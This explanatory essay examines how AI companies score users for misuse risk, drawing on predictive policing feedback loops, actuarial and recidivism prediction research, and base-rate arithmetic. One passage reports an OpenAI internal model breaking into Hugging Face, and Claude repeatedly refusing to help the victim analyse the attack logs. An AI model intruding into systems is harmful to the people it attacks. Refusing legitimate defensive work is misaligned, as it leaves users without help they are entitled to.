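If a company uses its labels to decide where to look next, an early error can also sustain itself. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied this in policing. They compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. The survey suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely poor, non-white areas as elsewhere. (The article speaks of arrests for simplicity. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) specifies that the data were the police department's crime reports.)

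Lum and Isaac then gave these records to the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold forecasts of where crime would occur. The algorithm mostly picked places the police already watched. In a further simulation, they assumed that officers would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places and its forecasts for the rest of the city kept growing.

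Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour, so officers will visit that area more often in future. If a visit to A finds a crime with probability λ_A and a visit to B with probability λ_B, the chance that the next added ball is red is

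*n*_A λ_A / (*n*_A λ_A + *n*_B λ_B)

where *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of red and black balls. The chance depends on how much crime there is in A, but also on how often officers already go there.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, and the police never discover that the areas are alike. If the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, all the patrols eventually go to the second area, although the correct split is 48 to 52. This happens because the urn records the crimes police find but not the visits where they find none.

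Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they reach the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If two areas have crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the first should get 48 per cent of the patrols. The formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives it 46 per cent when reports match the true crime rates and count equally with officers' discoveries. That error is small, but larger differences in crime produce larger errors, and people don't report every sort of crime equally.

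A field trial supports the view that the feedback loop is less dangerous when a tool uses reported crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police, where a daily lottery decided whether officers got a patrol map from an algorithm or from a police analyst. The algorithm worked from burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of map, but the trial couldn't detect a bias that the analysts shared with the algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for tools that work from arrests or from crimes that police have discretion over, or for tools that use personal information. Similarly, PredPol told Mic that it left out drug crime because officers can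 enforce drug laws selectively (*(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*).

AI misuse scores have all the features that Brantingham and colleagues worry about. Few victims know which AI company to complain to, so the company discovers most violations itself, and its reviewers have discretion over what counts as a violation. OpenAI monitors users it considers high risk more closely. This can create a feedback loop that keeps raising their scores if the company counts the violations it finds without adjusting for how closely it looked. OpenAI hasn't said whether it makes this adjustment.

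For a single account, the process stops when the company either bans the user or records that a thorough review found nothing and lowers the score. But if the company retrains the score on its bans, the same error can spread to other users whose activity resembles the banned user's.

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose that if officers spend 90 per cent of their days in one area, the police should discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there before updating the forecast. An AI company could get the same effect by giving more weight to violations that it was unlikely to find. In the example of the security accounts, each violation found would count twice among users who had a one in two chance of review and 20 times among those who had a one in 20 chance. Both groups would then have an estimated violation rate of 1 per cent, which is the true rate. The method requires every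 kind of account to have a known chance of review, so it needs some random audits. It also assumes that reviewers judge what they find correctly.

### Why intent is hard to label

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI deactivated the account of a security researcher who posts on X as log4j, giving "Cyber Abuse" as the reason. He also lost about $500 in credit, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Two days earlier he had published his work on his own 2025 Samsung television. He had reverse-engineered its software, taking the code apart to work out how it functioned, with help from OpenAI's services. Borja's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* (2026) reported his claim that such sets capture sound and screenshots for advertising.

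He said he had only ever studied his own devices on his own equipment, and had never used OpenAI's services to look for malicious vulnerabilities or write attack code. On 26 October Eric Raymond, a well-known open-source programmer, publicly attacked the AI companies' restrictions. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that the company didn't prohibit reverse-engineering with Codex, its coding agent. He said the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" (Koebler, 2026, *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*). On 3 November, 11 days after the ban, log4j posted an email in which OpenAI said it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, apologised and restored the account. The email didn't mention reverse-engineering or explain what had gone wrong.

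Someone who wants to stop his television from spying on him and someone who wants to take over thousands of other people's televisions both begin by extracting the software, translating it into readable code and looking for services that listen on the network. They differ in what they do afterwards, probably outside the chat. A reviewer who labels the conversation therefore has to guess the user's intent, and a score trained on such labels will reproduce the reviewers' guesses.

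For 11 days, OpenAI's records presumably listed log4j as a cyber abuser. If the company had trained a score on its bans then, his work would have been used as an example of abuse. An apology to the user doesn't correct the training data unless someone also changes the label. Log4j had a public following and press coverage, which may have helped him get his ban reversed. Koebler reports that other people who used Codex to reverse-engineer hardware or their own code also received warnings or restrictions. Those who gave up and switched to another company's model would still be labeled as misusers in the data.

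Defenders have the same problem. 新智元 reports that after one of OpenAI's internal models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude. Claude often refused because its safeguards treated decoding attack logs as an attack. Hugging Face then switched to an open model on its own machines and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,000 actions. If Anthropic had labelled the refused requests as attempted misuse, it would have recorded the victim as an attacker.

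A user named tanwe writes in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that he recruits security staff and had pasted candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them for jobs. He says the résumés contained phrases such as "exploit development" because the candidates had done such work for clients who had authorised it. OpenAI deactivated his account for cyber abuse and rejected his appeal with what he took to be a form letter. A staff member then moved the matter to a private support ticket, and the outcome isn't public. His post is the only evidence for these events, and OpenAI may have had other grounds that he left out or didn't know about.

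If his account is accurate, somebody or something treated a mention of exploit development as a violation of the rule against cyber abuse. The résumés do mention exploit development, but pasting in a résumé doesn't break that rule. *Judging facts, judging norms*, a study of how people label training data, warns against using factual labels, such as whether a text mentions a topic, to train a model that judges whether someone broke a rule. Factual labels are tempting to use because reviewers answer factual questions faster and agree on them more often.

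### Firmer labels

Some misuse is less ambiguous. An online service can compare an uploaded image's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse images. A match leaves little doubt about what the image is, although someone other than the account's owner may have uploaded it. Confirmed attack infrastructure can be nearly as strong evidence. If a user is running the server that collects passwords from an active attack, nobody has to infer his intent from the tone of his questions. But the evidence has to show that he controls the server, because a defender who pastes in captured malware will also paste in the server's address.

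A company that trained its score mainly on such cases would have much more reason to trust it. But firm labels exist only for misusers whom somebody traced. A score trained on them may catch careless criminals but miss careful ones, and its training data would include almost no lone users who plan violence and tell nobody else.

Context can settle some dual-use cases. The recruiter offered to show OpenAI his job postings and recruitment records, which would be quick to check, and a penetration tester can produce a client's written permission. A company can also verify users' identities in advance, as OpenAI does for its trusted access programme. These checks work best for people whose employer or client can vouch for them. A hobbyist like log4j could prove he owns his television with a photograph and a receipt, but every set of the same model runs much the same software, so owning one doesn't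 show what he means to do with the flaws he finds.

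## How accurately actuarial tools predict individual behaviour

Even if an AI company knew which of its past users had meant harm, it would still have to predict which present users do. Psychologists have studied how well people and formulas make this kind of prediction since the 1950s. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing actuarial rules with clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts of a case and forms a judgement. The rules generally did at least as well as the experts.

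Later researchers have mostly agreed with Meehl. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that the rules were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts on average. The rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In a later preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl himself put the share of studies favouring the experts at no more than 5 per cent. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) also found a modest advantage for the rules, in 67 studies of mental health practitioners.

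In many of the studies, the two methods were about equally accurate. A company with millions of accounts to assess would still have reason to prefer the rule, because it is cheap to apply and gives the same answer from the same facts.

### Why crude sums do well

The rule can be simple. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared human judges with two kinds of formula. One used weights fitted to past cases. The other put all the factors on the same scale and added them with equal weights, much as Burgess had done with his parolees. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with what happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

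| What was predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' first-year grades | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings by staff | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every row, and better than the fitted weights in two of the three. (The judges' figure for Oregon comes from only 23 students.) Dawes suggests that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per factor to predict new cases better than equal weights do. The diagnosis study, where fitted weights did better, had 861 patients and only 11 test scores. A company with 50 confirmed misusers and ten signals would probably do better by weighting the signals equally.

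Crude sums also work because moderate changes to the weights make little difference. If two factors are unrelated, a score that counts the first twice and a score that counts the second twice still correlate at 0.80. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the doctors had recorded did.

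A simple sum only works if each factor points in the same direction whatever the others are. Higher test scores nearly always count in a student's favour. A request for attack code usually counts against a user, but it is an ordinary request from someone who has just uploaded a client's permission for a security test. A company using a simple sum therefore has to define its signals carefully, for example by counting attack requests only when the user has no verified authorisation. Dawes judged the formulas by correlation, which mostly measures how well they rank people, not how well calibrated they are.

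### How much the tools miss

Even the better method's correlations in the table are far from 1. A university dean told Dawes that doubling a correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 was no great achievement, since "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the formula explained 16 per cent of the variation in students' results instead of 4 per cent, and that nobody had shown the remaining 84 per cent to be predictable.

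Violence is hard to predict too. In *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) combined 73 samples with about 24,800 people from 13 countries. They counted people as flagged if a tool rated them at moderate or high risk. The tools for violent offending had a median AUC of 0.72. These tools flagged 92 per cent of the people who went on to be violent, but also 64 per cent of those who didn't. A median of 41 per cent of the people flagged went on to be violent, and a median of 91 per cent of those rated low risk committed no violent offence.

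In the typical sample for these tools, 32 per cent of people offended. With 1,000 such people, a tool with these error rates would flag about 730, of whom 294 would be violent and 435 would not. It would clear about 270, of whom 26 would be violent. So the tools are more useful for deciding whom to leave alone than whom to detain. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't support using them on their own to decide detention, sentencing or release.

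Other tools do about as well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 from a review of six pretrial tools, and 0.57 to 0.75 from the larger studies of sentencing tools. Few of the studies check calibration, so a court often can't tell whether to trust the stated probabilities.

The low ceiling on accuracy also makes it hard for an elaborate tool to outperform simpler methods. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited online, most of whom had little or no expertise in criminal justice. Each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62 per cent of the time on average, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. COMPAS has 137 features, but a formula using only two was nearly as accurate. Those two were age and number of previous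 convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained only a few highly relevant facts, and participants learned after each guess whether they were right. Nearly half of the defendants reoffended, so participants who assumed a high rate weren't far wrong. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment under these conditions, they got nearly the same result, but the formulas did better than people on the three other datasets they tried.

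In one set of defendants studied by Lin and colleagues, 11 per cent were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS predicted correctly 89 per cent of the time. Participants who got feedback were right 83 per cent of the time, and those who got none were right 60 per cent of the time, because they kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had told them the true rate. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime would have matched COMPAS's accuracy, so the researchers also tested how well each method ranked people by risk. In a set where 9 per cent reoffended, they gave participants ten extra facts about each person. The half that participants considered riskiest contained 58 per cent of the reoffenders, barely better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R contained 74 per cent, and the riskiest half according to a model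 the researchers fitted themselves contained 80 per cent.

A reviewer of AI accounts works under conditions much like those in which Lin's participants did worst. Serious misuse is rare, the logs are long, and the reviewer seldom learns what the user did afterwards. Lin's participants weren't professionals, so trained reviewers may do better, but a company shouldn't assume that reviewers can reliably improve on a score just by reading more.

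Detailed data does not guarantee accurate predictions about individuals. For the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The researchers scored the predictions against results they had withheld, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

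A simple formula using four variables chosen by an expert did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

### What a group's rate says about one person

Fazel and colleagues, quoted in National Elf Service's *Review finds insufficient evidence base*, thought the tools could "roughly classify individuals at the group level" but could not safely determine what one person would do. In 2007 the risk researchers Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke tried to calculate how imprecise a prediction about one person is.

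Hart, Michie and Cooke used confidence intervals, which show how far a rate estimated from a limited sample may be from the true rate. If 30 out of 100 parolees in a risk group violate parole, a standard formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 22 to 40 per cent for the group's true rate. To get an interval for an individual, the researchers put a sample size of one into the same formula, which in this example gives 2 to 90 per cent. They found similarly wide intervals for two commonly used tools and concluded that the tools' results were virtually meaningless for individuals.

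The statisticians Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid rejected this argument in 2015. The width of a confidence interval depends on how much data went into the estimate. The 30 per cent rate came from 100 parolees, and it is still based on 100 parolees when a parole board applies it to the next man. A sample of one could not have produced that rate, since one man either violates parole or doesn't. Imrey and Dawid were right, because the argument they rejected would also imply that a doctor can't tell a smoker anything about his risk of lung cancer, however many smokers researchers have followed.

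Hart, Michie and Cooke had confused two sources of error. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, a follow-up to the Fragile Families Challenge, separate them:

expected squared error = spread of individuals around their group's true average + squared error in the estimate of that average

Here a group means everyone with the same recorded data. If the outcome is yes or no and the true rate is *p*, the first term is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for a rate of 30 per cent. The second term is about 0.21 divided by the sample size, or 0.002 for 100 parolees. Setting the sample size to one raises the second term to 0.21, so ordinary differences between parolees are counted as ignorance about the group.

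Those differences are real, though, and all that remains of the argument is Burgess's old warning that a group's rate doesn't show what one member will do. The rate also depends on which facts someone recorded. Suppose 30 per cent of accounts with a certain pattern of security questions belong to misusers, but the figure is 5 per cent among those registered with a university email address and 40 per cent among the rest. A company that ignores email addresses gives a student with a university address a risk of 30 per cent, while one that uses them gives him 5 per cent. Both scores can be perfectly calibrated. "This user has a 30 per cent risk" therefore means "30 per cent of the users who look like this in our records are misusers". That helps a company decide which accounts to review, since it can expect about 300 misusers in 1,000 such accounts.

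### When equally good models disagree

An individual's score also depends on the choice of model, because two models can be equally accurate overall but make opposite predictions about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) measured how often it happens, using data from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi combines 43 facts about a prisoner to estimate the risk that he will commit another crime and return to prison within five years of release.

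Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal definition of reoffending into an algorithm, which they used to label 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They then found 78 simple scoring formulas that were within one percentage point of the best one they had found on the training data and had similarly small gaps in error rates between groups of prisoners. The formulas gave quite different weights to the same facts, and the justice department could reasonably have chosen any of them.

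Singh and Castillo tested the 78 formulas on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two formulas picked at random gave the same answer for 91 per cent of these people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent. The researchers' single formulas were each wrong for roughly 35 per cent of people. With that error rate, two formulas from a set of 78 could in principle agree only 54 per cent of the time on average, but the formulas mostly made the same mistakes, as did the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge.

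For the other 30 per cent or so of people, at least one formula disagreed with the rest, so the answer depended on which formula the department chose. Most of these people were close to the threshold. The 30 per cent is specific to these 78 formulas, and a wider search might have found others that disagreed about more people. Earlier researchers, who required only that the models be similarly accurate, found considerably more disagreement in the COMPAS data.

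Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 formulas produces. The table compares this policy with RisCanvi and with the average of their individual formulas, for people released in 2019.

| Method | Correct predictions | False positive rate | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Single new formula | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
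| Lowest of 78 scores | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Classifying people as high risk only when several equally accurate formulas agree cuts the false positive rate by about a third, but it misses nearly twice as many reoffenders as a single formula does. Singh and Castillo defend this tradeoff for decisions that punish people, because they think the institution should bear the consequences of its own uncertainty. An AI company could similarly train several equally accurate models, ban an account only if all of them flag it, and send accounts that only some of them flag to a reviewer.

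### Moving a tool to new people and new times

A tool that works for the people it was built on may do worse for others. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, a plan for a review of AI in psychiatric risk assessment, says that researchers have tested violence tools mostly on offenders and forensic patients and less on the general population. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) describes uncertainty about how much good evidence there is even in secure hospitals, where staff use the tools routinely. Results vary widely even among violence tools, whose positive predictive value ranged from 27 to 60 per cent in the middle half of Fazel and colleagues' samples.

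Fazel and Wolf (2018), in *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice*, count more than 200 tools for assessing the risk of violence in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry. They advise anyone choosing one to look for external validation, which means a test on people other than those the designers used. An AI company that built a score on consumer chats would need to test it again before applying it to a coding agent, whose ordinary users routinely ask about passwords and network access.

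Time has a similar effect, as officials using the 1938 Illinois parole table discovered. In Catalonia, 44 per cent of people released between 2010 and 2014 reoffended, compared with 29 per cent of those released in 2019. Singh and Castillo's single formulas wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the non-reoffenders in the training data, but 43 per cent of those in the 2019 group. Models nearly always do worse on people outside the training data, so the change over time may not explain the whole increase.

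RisCanvi missed 84 per cent of the reoffenders in 2019. Its accuracy was 71.5 per cent, about what the prisons would have got by predicting that nobody would reoffend. It had also missed 85 per cent among earlier releases, so this wasn't a recent decline. But the department rarely updates the training labels, because staff have to apply complicated legal rules to each case, and the tool was trained on a set of releases about one-seventeenth the size of Singh and Castillo's.

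If only the base rate has changed, and reoffenders and non-reoffenders otherwise look the same as before, a company or a prison can correct the scores with one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate ÷ odds at the old base rate)

With the Catalan rates, a prisoner who scored 50 per cent before should now score 34 per cent. This correction keeps the prisoners in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. It fails if the relationship between the facts used for scoring and the predicted outcome has changed.

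The conditions under which an AI company develops a risk score will often change. If the score counts refused requests as a sign of misuse, the count changes whenever the company releases a model that refuses more or less readily. A model with new abilities may also attract users on whom the old score has never been tested. Policy changes affect the labels too. OpenAI loosened its criteria for telling the police about a user after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so a risk model trained on its earlier referral decisions would learn criteria the company no longer uses.

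A prison at least has years to notice such changes. An AI company may replace its models and revise its policies every few months. If it waits for confirmed harm before labelling an account, its labels will describe users of a model it has already withdrawn. Labels based on reviewers' judgements are available sooner but are less reliable. Frequent updates can also raise a user's score overnight even if the user has done nothing new. To detect this, a company would need to calculate the old and new scores for the same accounts before each change and review every account that crosses the threshold.

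### Whether conversations can lift the ceiling

AI companies may predict behaviour better than courts because they have the user's own words. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning improves on simple formulas when it has only the few facts that court tools use. Lin and colleagues' statistical model ranked people more accurately when it had ten extra facts about each person, which suggests that court tools do badly partly because they have too little information.

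Lundberg and colleagues' interviews with 40 families from the Fragile Families study help to show which errors richer data could remove. Many of the families' children had done much better or worse at school than the most accurate model predicted. Some of these errors came from poor measurement. A girl they call Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Months of conversation with a chatbot might have captured this. In other cases the survey had no question about something important, such as the elderly neighbour who got one girl ready for school each morning.

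But other surprises came from events after the last survey. Bella's father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of school. Charles's grades collapsed in the term when he took his online classes in the basement and played video games there. They recovered when his mother stopped him. No description of these children at age nine, however detailed, could have included these later events. Similarly, a chat log can't record that an angry user will calm down next week, or that someone will sell him a gun.

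More detail also makes learning harder. 12,942 yes-or-no facts allow 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Hardly any two families look alike, so a model has to generalise from very different cases. Conversations vary even more. A language model helps because it has already learned from other text to recognise when differently worded requests mean the same thing, but it still needs to learn which conversations lead to real harm, and the company has few confirmed cases to train it on.

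How much conversation logs help therefore depends on what the company wants to know. If the question is whether a user broke a rule, the log may contain the violation itself, and the limit on court tools' accuracy hardly applies. Logs should also help the company judge a user's present intent when the user discusses plans openly, though much less when the work is dual-use, as in the log4j case. Forecasts of what someone will do months from now most resemble parole prediction and the Fragile Families Challenge, and richer text will probably help them least.

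Salganik and colleagues recommend that anyone considering a complex model first check whether it predicts better than a simple one, and whether the improvement justifies the added complexity. An AI company could compare a language model's judgement of whole accounts with a score that adds up points for four facts, such as the number of confirmed violations, their severity, how recent they are and whether the user has verified their identity. If the simple score predicted nearly as well on later accounts, the company would have good reason to use it, because a reviewer could check each fact and a user could dispute it.

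## Rare misuse and false positives

In a typical study of violence risk tools, about a third of the people assessed offend. An AI company has to find the few users who are planning attacks or building weapons among millions who are not. When misusers are that rare, even a very accurate score flags mostly innocent people.

Suppose a company has 100 million accounts, and one in 10,000 belongs to a serious misuser. The company's risk score correctly flags 90 per cent of the misusers' accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented, and the false positive rate is far lower than that of a typical tool for predicting violence.

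| | Serious misusers | Innocent users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 999,900 | 1,008,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 98,990,100 | 98,991,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 100,000,000 |

The positive predictive value is 9,000 out of 1,008,900, or 0.9 per cent. If a better score cuts the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent, the company still flags 99,990 innocent users, and the positive predictive value rises to 8.3 per cent.

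### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If π is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *q* the false positive rate, then

positive predictive value = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*q*)

The numerator is the share of all accounts that belong to misusers and get flagged. The denominator is the share that get flagged at all. A flag multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, as a single suspicious message does:

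odds after a flag = odds before the flag × *s*/*q*

In the example the ratio *s*/*q* is 90, so a flag turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into odds of about 1 to 111.

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is only efficient if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The company's score fails this standard because it is wrong about 1,000,900 accounts, whereas flagging nobody would be wrong about only 10,000. But the standard counts every mistake equally, and a company may reasonably think that missing a terrorist is worse than flagging a student.

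*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* reports that Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues confusing a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. Students and doctors at Harvard Medical School made a similar mistake when researchers described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Asked how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease, almost half answered 95 per cent. The right answer is about 2 per cent. A manager who hears that a score flags 90 per cent of misusers could just as easily conclude that a flagged user is 90 per cent likely to be a misuser.

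How strongly a flag indicates misuse therefore depends on the kind of misuse the company is looking for. The table shows the positive predictive value of a score with a sensitivity of 90 per cent.

| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% |

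Spam and fraud are far more common than work on weapons, and on some services they may be common enough for the upper rows of the table to apply. People trying to build a biological weapon must be rare enough to fall near the bottom of the table or below it. A company could therefore be right about most of the users it flags for spam and wrong about nearly everyone it flags for weapons, even if both scores had the same error rates. A single accuracy figure for all misuse would hide this difference.

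Test results can also mislead when the base rate in the test differs from the one in actual use. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a detector that catches 95 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. Its flags are right 95 per cent of the time if half the essays come from AI, but only about 16 per cent of the time if 1 per cent do. Researchers often test monitors on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, corrects for this by recalculating the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are right) for base rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

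*SITO* also uses the pessimistic end of each estimated error rate, because a small test that happens to find no false positives would otherwise imply that every flag is right. This precaution matters more as the base rate falls. In the example with 100 million accounts, at least half of the flags would be right only if the false positive rate were 0.009 per cent or less. By the method *SITO* uses, the company would have to score about 43,000 innocent accounts without a false flag before it could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low.

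*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) works out how strong a tool has to be for at least half its flags to be correct. Its likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate, so a base rate of 1 per cent requires a ratio of 99. The same requirement applies to neural networks and human judges. COMPAS had an estimated ratio of 4.3 in Broward County, Florida, just below the 4.8 required at the county's base rate of 17.3 per cent. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the required ratio is 9,999, and about four in every 10,000 flags from a tool as strong as COMPAS would be correct.

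### Raising the threshold

A company can raise the likelihood ratio by requiring more evidence before it flags anyone. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a search that counts each person's suspicious attributes and flags anyone who reaches a threshold. If innocent people acquire these attributes independently and by chance, the share who reach the threshold falls very fast as it rises.

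Suppose again that one user in 10,000 is a misuser, and that innocent users have one such attribute on average while misusers have six, with both counts following a Poisson distribution. If the company flags everyone with five or more attributes, it catches 71 per cent of misusers, but only 2 per cent of the users it flags are misusers. Raising the threshold to eight increases that share to 71 per cent but reduces the proportion of misusers caught to 26 per cent, which a company that mainly wanted to avoid wrongful bans might accept.

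But this improvement depends on innocent users being much alike. Suppose one innocent user in 1,000 is a penetration tester or security teacher whose work produces six suspicious attributes on average, the same as for a misuser. With a threshold of eight, the share of correct flags then falls from 71 to 9 per cent. These users outnumber the misusers ten to one, and the score doesn't distinguish the two groups, so at most one flag in 11 can be correct at any threshold. The company needs information that distinguishes security teachers from intruders, which more of the same signals won't provide.

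### Suicide and terrorism

Health systems face the same difficulty when they try to predict suicide. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed such models, which organisations including the US Department of Veterans Affairs were developing for large-scale use. According to SMI Adviser's summary, the models grouped patients by risk well, but under most models a flagged patient had a less than 1 per cent probability of dying by suicide.

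*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* shows that a model can rank patients well and still have a poor positive predictive value. Its models for visits to mental health specialists had an AUC of 0.86 for suicide deaths and 0.85 for attempts. The 5 per cent of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48 per cent of the deaths and 43 per cent of the attempts. But only 0.26 per cent of the patients in that group died by suicide within 90 days, while 5.4 per cent attempted it. The models ranked patients about equally well for both outcomes, so this roughly 20-fold difference is mainly because attempts are much more common than deaths.

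A hospital could still make good use of these scores by having a nurse phone everyone in the top group. A patient in no danger would lose a few minutes and might be glad of the call. If the hospital instead detained the whole group, it would lock up about 380 people for each one who would otherwise have died.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials considered searching the whole population's records for signs of terrorism. Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Harper, a policy director at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued against it in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They pointed out that a credit card company can learn what fraud looks like from thousands of known cases a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years and differ from one another. And because terrorists are so rare, a 99 per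 cent accurate search of 300 million people would flag about three million, nearly all of them innocent.

One of their examples is a search that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, ran after the attacks. He looked for people with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous, and five of the hijackers were on it. That is far better than picking Americans at random. But more than 99 per cent of the people on the list were not hijackers, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

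Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to follow links from known suspects instead. The authorities already suspected two of the 9/11 hijackers and knew they were in the country, and one of them was listed in the San Diego phone book. An AI company can do something similar by starting from a confirmed attack and looking for the accounts behind it. This avoids searching through every user, but it can't find a misuser with no known connection to a suspect.

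The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reached similar conclusions, though its committee saw more use for pattern-based searches. The committee thought these searches could help direct scarce investigative effort, but that officials should never arrest anyone or deny them rights solely because of a result. It considered identifying terrorists automatically neither feasible nor desirable.

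The National Research Council committee acknowledged that similar methods had worked well against fraud. But a bank usually learns which payments were fraudulent, and it can often clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer. An AI company can contact its users too, but a user's claim that his questions were for a class is harder to verify than a customer's confirmation that he made a purchase. The committee also considered inferring intentions more intrusive than assessing capabilities, because investigators usually infer intent from things like the people someone talks to and what he reads or searches for. An AI company has similar information about its users.

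### Testing twice

The figure of three million suspects sounds absurd partly because it is based on testing everyone once and treating everyone who fails as a terrorist. Taipale (2007) made this objection to Jonas and Harper before a Senate committee, in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. He accepted that a single test for something so rare would produce mostly false positives, but said that real systems work in stages. A first test that uses few resources removes most people from suspicion, and investigators examine only the rest more closely. Taipale also thought that investigators could look for more common activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft or buying weapons, which would give them more examples to learn from.

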